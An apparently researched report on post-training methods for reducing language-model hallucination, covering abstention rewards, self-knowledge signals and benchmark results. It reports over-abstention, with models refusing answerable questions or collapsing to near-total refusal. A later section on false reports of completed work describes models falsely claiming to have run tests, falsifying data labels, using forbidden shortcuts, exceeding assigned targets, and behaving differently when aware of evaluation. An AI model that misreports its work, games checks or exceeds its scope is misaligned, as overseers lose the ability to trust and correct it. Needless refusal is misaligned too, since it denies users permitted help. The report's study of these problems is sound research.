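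Once a model abstains on everything, it stops learning. If all eight samples in a group are abstentions, their scores are identical and every advantage is zero. If the model still attempts a question 1% of the time, only 8% of groups will include an attempt, and the attempt must also be correct to teach the model to answer more often. Gao and colleagues call this problem the "abstention trap". In one of their runs, the model reached 100% abstention and learned nothing more.

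A model can learn to abstain on questions it can answer because all questions share its parameters. Training on hard questions can therefore change how it responds to easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that, under a simpler learning algorithm, the model would not abstain on questions it can answer if it could adjust its behaviour on each question separately. In their analysis, collapse also requires that answering every question loses points on average, which a high L makes likely. With a 9-point penalty for errors, even a model that gets 85% of the training questions right would lose points by answering them all.

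The KL penalty, which should keep a model close to its starting behaviour, doesn't prevent the collapse. Let P be the probability that the model attempts an answer. The effects of the reward and the penalty on the model's choice are both multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% but only about 0.001 when P is 0.1%. Both effects therefore shrink as the model stops answering. The penalty for never answering is also small. A model that originally answered 88% of questions would incur a penalty of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, for answering none. At β = 0.01, that is about 0.02 points per question.

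Comparing answers within groups can also cancel the effect of the developer's choice of L. Once attempts are rare, a group of eight usually contains at most one. That attempt gets an advantage of √7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whether an error loses 1 point or 9, so the threshold becomes 50% for every L. If the developer chose L = 4.5 to set a threshold of 82%, training would still encourage answers with a 50–82% chance of being right.

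Che and colleagues made the 1.5-billion-parameter model collapse using an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. In all three runs, its median probability of attempting them fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it still got 94–97% right. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse.

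A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but there was only one such run. In both experiments, the researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything lost points, and the model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or refuse. They did not test refusals in free-form text.

A developer could easily miss the collapse. As the model stops answering, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve appears to show progress.

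Even a small reward for abstaining can teach a model to refuse almost every question. Zhang and colleagues gave their search agents 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal, so an agent would score higher on average by answering whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. But an agent without prior fine-tuning refused 99.9% of the questions, although the same kind of agent got 49% right when there was no reward for refusing. The researchers suggest that refusing is much easier to learn than searching in several steps.

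In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar sensitivity on medical exam questions. They gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. When they raised the reward for abstaining from −0.25 to 0, a model with 2 billion parameters went from abstaining on 7% of questions to 78%. At 0.3, it abstained on every question, while a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on 41%. The test had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the increase from 7% to 78% is far too large to be chance.

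On open-ended mathematics problems, the smaller model failed in the opposite way and never abstained after training. It had said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its answers before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to strengthen.

TruthRL used the ternary reward without collapsing. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may not have met their condition for collapse. This is plausible for CRAG with documents, where the Llama model that answered everything got 60% right and so would have earned a positive score. Gao and colleagues reran the ternary reward on Natural Questions without documents, where both models began with more wrong answers than right ones. After training, Llama abstained on 54% of the questions and Qwen on 83%.

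### Repairs and what they cost

KARL's reward depends on whether any sample in the group is right. If at least one is, a right answer earns 1 and both errors and abstentions earn −1, so the model loses points for abstaining on a question it answered correctly in another sample. If none is right, an abstention earns 1 and an error earns −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use a right-or-wrong reward that gives 0 to both errors and abstentions, so groups of responses containing only these do not teach the model to abstain. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps the model abstaining some of the time. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward. Both halves of the first stage matter. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage did not restore the behaviour.

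KARL also lowers the threshold for guessing. Suppose a model samples eight responses to a question, and seven of them attempt an answer, each with probability p of being right. For the eighth, abstaining earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while answering earns 1 with probability p. These probabilities are equal when p is about 20%, and above that guessing has the higher expected reward. In the example of the chemist, a guess with a 30% chance of being right would again be better than abstaining, at least until more of the samples were abstentions. This may explain why KARL's models gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones, than those trained with the ternary reward.

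Zhang and colleagues instead measure p, the share of attempts in which an earlier version of the agent answers a training question correctly. The reward for refusing to answer that question is 1 − p^γ, where the developer chooses γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the reward is 0.21 when p = 0.3 and 0.45 when p = 0.05. The reward for refusing falls if the agent refuses more often than expected across a batch of questions.

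The table compares these methods with versions of the same models that almost never abstain. The last column shows the number of right answers lost for each error avoided.

| Test and model | Method | Right | Wrong | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | |
| | Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 0.66 |
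| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 0.50 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5 7B | Right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | |
| | Ternary reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 0.43 |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 0.28 |
| Multi-step search, Qwen2.5 7B | No reward for refusing | 55.2% | 43.6% | |
| | Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 0.39 |
| | Reward varied by question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 0.15 |

All these ratios of right answers lost to errors avoided are well below those for random abstention, which are 1.29 for Llama, 0.59 for Qwen on Natural Questions and 1.27 for the search agent. But a method that abstains less tends to have a lower ratio, because the errors that are easiest to recognise are usually avoided first. The ternary reward avoided more errors than KARL. For each extra error avoided, it lost 1.5 more right answers with Llama, which is more than L = 1 can justify, but only 0.75 more with Qwen. By the ternary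 reward's own scoring, KARL was therefore better for Llama and worse for Qwen.

The search agents are easier to compare directly, because both methods left about the same number of errors. Varying the reward by question preserved four more right answers per hundred, but this was the best of several settings, and the advantage was smaller at others. With γ = 0.5, the agent refused 31% of questions at a price of 0.30, while with a fixed reward of 0.4 it refused 34% at a price of 0.34.

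Another repair, from *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), keeps the ternary reward but adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the share of attempts in the group that were right. It beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets in a single training run, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

Developers can also leave the answering model alone and train a separate selector to decide which answers to show. Terven and colleagues did this for Qwen3-14B. Their selector released answers to 31% of trivia questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simple confidence filter released answers to 20%, and 23% of those were wrong. The selector did better than the filter in all three training runs. They also tested three changes to reinforcement learning, but the effects varied so much between runs that none was clearly an improvement. On a second set of questions,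 even the selector scored slightly lower than a system that never answered.

### What abstention does not do

Abstention replaces a false answer with no answer, so a user who wants to know where the chemist studied still has to look it up. When answering from memory in the TruthRL tests, both models gave slightly fewer right answers after ternary training. Access to documents did increase right answers, from 31.0% to 44.4% for the ternary-trained Llama.

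This kind of training also needs a reference answer for each question, so that the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones. Grading mistakes can teach the model to withhold what it knows. Terven and colleagues used a program that accepted only listed answers. When they reviewed 150 responses by hand, they found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. They chose the responses to cover different kinds of cases, so these figures do not estimate the program's overall error rate. Gao and colleagues add that three scores are too coarse for long answers, which can be partly right.

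Recognising that a question is unanswerable is a different skill for a model from recognising gaps in its own knowledge. For an unanswerable question, Liang and colleagues give a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if the model correctly identifies what is missing. For an answerable question, they give 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". This should teach a model to notice when a problem leaves a variable undefined, for example. But on a solvable problem that is too hard for the model, even a wrong guess earns a higher reward than "I don't know".

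Abstention may also affect some users much more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and under-represented groups, so training them to refuse based on their past success would make them refuse more often on those subjects. People asking about those subjects would get fewer false answers, but also fewer answers overall.

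## Does the improvement extend to questions the grader never scored?

Users ask far more questions than any grader can score in training. Training can still affect the answers to questions that were never scored, because models have internal signals of whether they know something, and these signals work across many subjects. In most tests on new subjects, though, training changed how often a model abstained more than it improved the choice of which questions to skip. Some models trained to abstain refused more than half of the answerable questions on a new test, and one almost stopped abstaining.

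### What can carry over

Teaching a model where one chemist studied doesn't help it answer the same question about another, because such facts are arbitrary. But a model that learns to abstain whenever a certain internal signal is weak will also abstain on questions about chemists missing from its training set, provided the signal is weak for them too.

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, found a signal of this kind for names. Researchers can identify features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular concepts, and turn them up or down. In this model, features that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name suppresses them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress the features, so the model says it has no record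 of him. When researchers turned up the features for known answers, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin. It sometimes expressed uncertainty about Jordan when they turned those features down.

The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested detail. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Turning down the features for known names eventually made it decline to answer. The researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism, because their interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, and turning up the features for unknown names did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

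In other experiments, a base model had features for known and unknown names, and changing those features also affected refusals in the chat model built from it. Post-training may therefore only need to connect an existing signal to a new response.

### How well the signal works on new subjects

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested such a signal on tasks outside its training. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a model with 52 billion parameters, then trained the model to predict, before answering, its chance of being right. The table shows how often a question the model could usually answer got a higher score than one it usually couldn't. Guessing would give 50%.

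| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 86% | 87% |
| Arithmetic | 93% | 99% |
| Python functions | 69% | 88% |
| Mathematics word problems | 62% | 75% |
| Story completion | 61% | 85% |

Training on trivia gave a good signal for arithmetic, perhaps because difficult sums are easy to recognize, but a weak one for stories. Neither training set contained mathematics word problems, yet training on the more varied set raised the result on them from 62% to 75%. More varied training can therefore help with subjects the grader never scored.

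The predictions were often too low on new tasks, even where their ranking was useful. They were consistently low for stories, so a threshold that worked for trivia would have made the model decline almost every story. Larger models generally transferred better.

The score might also reflect how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text. Each model gave an average score of 46–48% to questions that only it answered correctly and 41% to questions that only the other answered correctly. The difference is evidence of a small amount of self-knowledge. It may be small because questions that only one of two similar models answers correctly are probably borderline for both.

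### Why models answer despite the signal

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of their test questions had no definite answer, and others came with a text that lacked the necessary information. Before a model wrote anything, they calculated

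Δ = score of the likeliest first token of an answer − score of the likeliest first token of an abstention.

A positive Δ means the model leans toward answering. The sign of Δ matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models did distinguish between the two. But it was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions on average.

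To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one. They first set the gates to make Δ higher on answerable questions and lower on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed every gate towards open in one run and towards closed in another. The components whose gates resisted this pressure made up the circuit, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that had built up.

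Strengthening the abstention components only partly stopped the models from answering unanswerable questions. Multiplying the components' output by up to three reduced these answers by about a third, but increased refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the output was multiplied by 1,000. Removing the components that favoured answering made the models much worse at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions, so those components also carry useful information.

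A small classifier that read the circuit's components separately did better than Δ, which adds them together. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and reduced refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two sets of questions absent from its training, the average improvement was 6.9 points, compared with 12.2 points here. The models therefore contained information that they did not fully use. But the classifier was added to the models, so the experiment doesn't show that training could make them use this information without it. The study also excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the wrong university for a real chemist.

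Training a model to abstain on doubtful questions will also leave in place any misconception that it recalls as readily as a fact.

### From one subject to another

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) directly tests whether abstention transfers. It trains Qwen2.5 models on questions about facts that change over time, including some questions with no valid answer, then tests them on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a supplied passage. The SQuAD test included 1,531 unanswerable questions.

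| Model | Training on time questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 1,266 (83%) | 1,047 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 1,052 (69%) | 665 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 11 (1%) | 4 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 193 (13%) | 19 |
| | Supervised fine-tuning | 1,062 (69%) | 330 |

Supervised fine-tuning brought both models to 69%, one from above and one from below, so it seems to have taught them to abstain at the same rate. For the larger model, it added 869 correct abstentions and 311 mistaken ones. The tradeoff was much worse on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, where fine-tuning added 26 correct abstentions and 90 mistaken ones.

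Reinforcement learning produced more correct abstentions than supervised fine-tuning on the easier set of time questions, but almost none of that gain carried over to SQuAD. The reward may explain much of this. It gave up to 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a correct abstention and 0 for any error. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions were unanswerable. A model that couldn't tell which ones would average 0.124 points per question by always abstaining. It would score higher by always answering if it got just over 7% of the answerable questions right, so training strongly favoured answering. When the researchers raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the model always abstained.

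Other models have become too cautious on new questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests how models answer questions using retrieved documents, includes two models that the Trust-Align project had already trained to abstain. The larger one, with 7 billion parameters, abstained on 89.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 57.0% for the model it was built from. But it also abstained on 57.3% of the answerable ones, up from at most 21.3%. The gap between the two rates was at least 35.7 points before abstention training and 32.4 points after it, so the model had not become better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

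The smaller Trust-Align model skipped 395 answerable questions. Other systems answered 65.7% of these correctly, compared with 68.5% of all the answerable questions. The skipped questions were therefore only slightly harder than answerable questions overall, and much of the extra skipping was unnecessary.

*Abstain-R1* trained a model to identify missing information. In most of the eight domains of one test, the model abstained more often on unanswerable questions, with similar accuracy on answerable ones. The paper also reports transfer to obscure questions about Carnatic music. Reasoning and abstention improved together most clearly when the test closely resembled the training. On *DeclineCraft*, the same model correctly abstained more often but answered fewer answerable questions. Wei and colleagues found that the factual training in TruthRL also reduced wrong answers in school mathematics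 without lowering accuracy.

A habit of guessing can also transfer to new questions. Gao and colleagues found that training with a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy on tests outside the training set, but eliminated abstention on those tests.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) shows how much the result can depend on the test. Leading models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in some of its 20 datasets and on almost none in others. Post-training generally increased abstention, except on questions that left out necessary context. The stage that used verifiable rewards reduced abstention.

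### Longer answers, conversations and different wording

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to abstain only on short questions and then counted the false claims in its long answers. The improvement is likely to transfer less well to long answers. A short question requires one decision, whether to answer. In a biography, the model may be right to start writing because it knows of the person, but it must then decide whether to state each detail. Recognising the person can keep the model from detecting that it doesn't know a detail, as happened with Karpathy's papers. Suppose a biography calls for ten details that the model doesn't know, and the model has a 27% chance of inventing each one. If those chances are independent, 96% of such biographies will contain at least one invented detail.

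There also seems to be no direct test of whether improvement on single questions carries over to conversations, but Kadavath and colleagues' results suggest a reason it might not. When they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, their model's predicted chance of being right was 18%. It rose to 78% when they added an article containing the answer. Incorrect hints for mathematics problems also misled the predictions to some extent. Models usually have no explicit way to tell their own earlier text from text that someone else supplied. So if a model names the wrong university in its first reply, that reply could make it more confident when the user asks a follow-up question.

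Even a change of wording can make a model's answers inconsistent with what it reports knowing. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous coal, but answered that it didn't know when first asked whether it knew the answer. On another question, it answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. After training for consistency, it answered the first question correctly and declined to answer the second under both wordings. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the training works.

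### From one language to others

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tests whether internal signals transfer between languages. The researchers trained detectors on the internal activity of four models working in English, then used the detectors on other languages. They performed significantly worse than detectors trained on the target language. Training on several languages together removed most of the gap. The signals therefore exist in other languages, but a detector trained only on English often misses them.

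What a model knows can also depend on the language. *CCL-XCoT* (2025) reports that 85% of answers were free of hallucinations in English, compared with 24% in languages with little training text. This gap measures overall performance, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of abstention training is lost in other languages. Prompting models to reason with the help of a language with more training text increased hallucination-free answers in Chinese, Malay and Tamil by 37–38% on average, so the models evidently already had some of the missing knowledge.

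Developers who translate an English training set therefore need to test what the model can recall in each language. If it can recall a fact in English but not in Tamil, it should answer in English and abstain in Tamil. Labels based only on what it can recall in English would train it to guess in Tamil.

### False reports of completed work

Whether a grader can detect a false report of completed work depends on what information it receives. Few users check whether an assistant ran the tests it claims to have run, but a grader with a log of the assistant's commands can check. Training with such logs should make these false claims rarer, but many claims about a model's work can't be checked against a log.

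Claude 3.5 Haiku gives an example of each kind. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. Anyone could tell from a log of its tool use that this claim was false. In another case, the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested, but presented its steps as an ordinary calculation. Researchers discovered this by examining the model's internal activity, and could not have detected it from a log of its actions.

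OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. One test measured how often each model ended a coding task with a misleading message, such as a false claim to have completed or verified work. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol did this four times as often as Astra. In another test, the task normally required a web search, but the search tool was unavailable. Sol was ten times as likely as Astra to fail to mention this.

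OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, so the rate of dishonest reports on these tasks doesn't estimate how often users receive them. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. OpenAI changed much of the training between the two models, from the pretraining data to the grading, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a better-informed grader.

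OpenAI also had both models continue 54,218 past internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged lower-severity misbehaviour, such as exaggerated claims of success, in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and the card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct. Astra's lower rate may therefore be partly due to misbehaviour the monitor missed.

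Awareness of being tested adds further doubt. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. When asked afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41–51% of samples, depending on the setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's behaviour in general.

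The card's most direct test of transfer concerns cheating rather than false reports. OpenAI had penalised cheating on other tasks, and built a new test with very hard security problems and a forbidden shortcut. Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Astra's good behaviour carried over much less well to a different simulation by the UK AI Security Institute. It attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out.

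### Training a model to confess

A developer could also ask the model for a confession after each task, listing what it skipped, invented or failed to do. The developer would score the confession for accuracy, separately from the task. Otherwise a coding assistant that admitted its tests had failed might score lower than one that claimed they had passed.

Suppose an accurate confession earns 1, and a false denial earns 0 if the grader detects it and 1 otherwise. If the grader detects false denials with probability d, confessing earns d more on average than denying. If the grader has a complete log, d is close to 1 when the model hides that it never ran a test. But d is close to 0 when the model hides that it worked backwards from the user's suggestion in a calculation, so the reward gives it almost no direct reason to confess.

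A model trained to confess honestly to the first kind of misconduct might still confess honestly to the second. To test this, researchers could withhold the logs of some kinds of misconduct from the grader during training, then check the model's confessions against those logs.

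## How much less do released models hallucinate, and why do they still do it?

Developers combine many of these methods in the models they release, and add more data, longer reasoning and web search. These models usually state fewer falsehoods than their predecessors, although some updates have stated more. Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the test. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPT-5 family's rate can be as low as 1% in long answers on well-documented topics. On the paper's own test of hard questions that require citations, GPT-5's rate was about 65% even when it reasoned first.

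One explanation for the remaining errors, from Kalai and colleagues, is that most leading benchmarks give credit only for right answers, so a developer who picks the model with the best scores will tend to pick one that guesses.

### What developers report

OpenAI's newer models have not always hallucinated less than its older ones. In 2025, its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini gave false answers about people more often than the older o1 did. The next generation did better, at least on the short factual questions of SimpleQA. According to figures Kalai and colleagues took from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong. Accuracy fell slightly, from 24% to 22%, while abstentions rose from 1% to 52%. Such low accuracy suggests that both models answered from memory, since GPT-5-thinking gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right with web search.

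Aigazine, a news site, gives results from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2. They come from thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims, as a share of claims | Answers with a major error, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The size of the improvement depends on which earlier model is the baseline. The share of answers with a major error was 34% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 21% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 made such errors more often than GPT-5, the model it replaced. A language model with web access graded the answers. The error rate also depends heavily on whether the tested model itself can search the web.

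OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. We can't tell from this relative figure how common false claims still are, because the rate could have fallen from 20% of claims to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. The number of false claims can also drop because a model makes fewer claims overall.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It measured the share of responses with any error and how often the model repeated the reported error. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI gives the values only in a chart and does not say whether search was on. It also warns that these conversations produce far more errors than ordinary use. Earlier models had failed in all of them, so a new model could avoid some of the reported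 errors just because it is a different model.

An update can also make a model's factual errors more frequent. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version had higher rates of factual error than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though its rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, its answers were 12% shorter and its length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100.

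### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

Independent tests put the same questions to models from different developers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a widely quoted example from a company that compares AI models. It tests recall of facts in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions).

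This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. The company also publishes a net score from −100 to 100, in which right answers gain points, wrong ones lose points and abstentions carry no penalty. A score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort. Astra was also more accurate, by 4 percentage points. Suppose that Sol got 55 of 100 questions right. It would have answered about 41 of the other 45 wrongly, while Astra would have got 59 right and about 21 wrong. About 43% of the answers Sol gave would have been wrong, compared with 26% of Astra's.

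The most accurate model does not necessarily make the fewest errors. The table below combines published figures with others calculated by assuming that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, which under this assumption implies a hallucination rate of 86%. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), an arrowtsx.dev blog post based on the company's table, gives the same rate, which supports the assumption.

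| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on version 1.1. Per hundred questions, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about nine fewer correct answers than Claude but also about 17 fewer wrong ones, so its net score was higher.

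A low hallucination rate is also a poor guide on its own, because a model that abstained on every question would score 0%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but Gemini 4 Argon had a lower rate, at 4%. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

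Even with these caveats, the best models have improved a lot. When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score on the original version later reached 33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 44 with GPT-6 Astra. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Carbon's 54 is not directly comparable with these earlier scores.

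Training on the published questions does not seem to explain the scores. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points.

The ranking may change as new models come out. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon among that month's releases.

### What web search fixes

AA-Omniscience tests recall in short answers, while HalluHard tests models in conversations where the instructions require them to cite sources for factual claims. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and used a subset to compare models. Another language model generated a follow-up question after each of the first two answers.

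In law, research and medicine, the researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer. A grader based on GPT-5-mini searched for the cited source, read the full text where necessary, and checked whether the source existed as described and supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination, so a true statement with the wrong citation also counted. In programming, the hallucination rate was the share of answers that contained any invented package, import or function call.

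| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 without search | With search | GPT-5.2-thinking without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, but most of the improvement came from research and medicine. Search made Claude slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse in law.

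For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated bad references from content that the cited source did not support. Search reduced bad references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2, a relative drop of about 80% for both models. Unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, a relative drop of 65%, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2, a drop of 30%. In percentage points, unsupported content fell at least as much as bad references because it started from a much higher rate.

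The errors that remain are harder for a user to notice. When a model uses search, its references usually lead to real papers, and the user has to read a paper to find out whether it supports the claim. One cause of these errors is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from their search results. Part of the difference between Claude and GPT is probably due to their choice of sources, since Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT cited more research papers.

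The grader also made errors. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with the human consensus on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content judgements. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgements. This error rate matters little when one model scores 60% and another 30%, but it could reverse the order of models whose scores are only a few points apart.

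### Where released models still go wrong

Early errors in a conversation can carry over into later answers. In the three fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation. In programming, the hallucination rate fell because the questions tended to narrow from building a whole program to fixing one function.

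Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to guess about obscure real works than about invented ones, where they abstained more often. Their separate test of 350 short questions asked about little-known artworks and research papers, and used the same wording to ask about works that did not exist. A plausible reason for the difference is that an obscure real title appears somewhere in the training text, unlike an invented one, so the model may recognise it without knowing the detail that the user wants. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers fits this pattern.

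More knowledge can make it harder for a model to abstain when it should. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Why these figures do not isolate training

Between releases, developers usually change the amount and choice of data, model size, reasoning time and tools, as well as post-training. HalluHard shows how much some of these changes matter. Among the GPT-5 models without extended reasoning, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for the smallest, 75.9% for the middle one and 71.8% for the largest. Reasoning lowered the largest model's rate to 64.8%. Adding search to GPT-5.2-thinking lowered its rate by more than 15 percentage points.

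More reasoning does not always reduce hallucination. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at medium effort, then fell to 25.7% at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that longer reasoning tends to produce more detailed answers, which contain more claims that can be wrong.

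Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2, both without extended reasoning or search, removes two of these differences. The average rate still fell, from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2. Better post-training may explain the fall, but so may better pretraining data or a different model size.

Comparing the two October versions of GPT-6 Luna comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training. OpenAI released them three weeks apart under the same name, so they probably share their pretraining. But the error rate rose with the update, which also changed the length and tone of the answers, so this comparison does not identify the cause either.

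Newer models are not better on every test. *HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against a reference model of an artificial world. On its 12 hardest combinations of level and text format, the older o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 15.5%. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 17.8%. These differences are small, and the combinations were chosen because several models did badly on them. Still, the results don't show the large improvement seen on AA-Omniscience.

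The controlled experiments in earlier sections are therefore better evidence of what a particular training method does. Figures for released models show what users get when developers combine all their methods.

### How choosing by accuracy rewards guessing

Post-training can reduce hallucinations, but released models still guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute part of this to developers comparing models on benchmarks that count only right answers. A model maximises its expected score on these benchmarks by never abstaining, even if its best guess is almost certainly wrong. A right-or-wrong reward in training creates the same incentive.

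Developers use such scores to choose data, model designs and training algorithms. Suppose a team has two versions of a model that have learned the same facts. One guesses when it is unsure, and the other abstains. The guessing version will get a few extra questions right by luck, so it will look more capable. A team that keeps the higher-scoring version each time will gradually select for guessing. This can happen even if the reward during training penalises wrong answers, because the team chooses between the models after training them.

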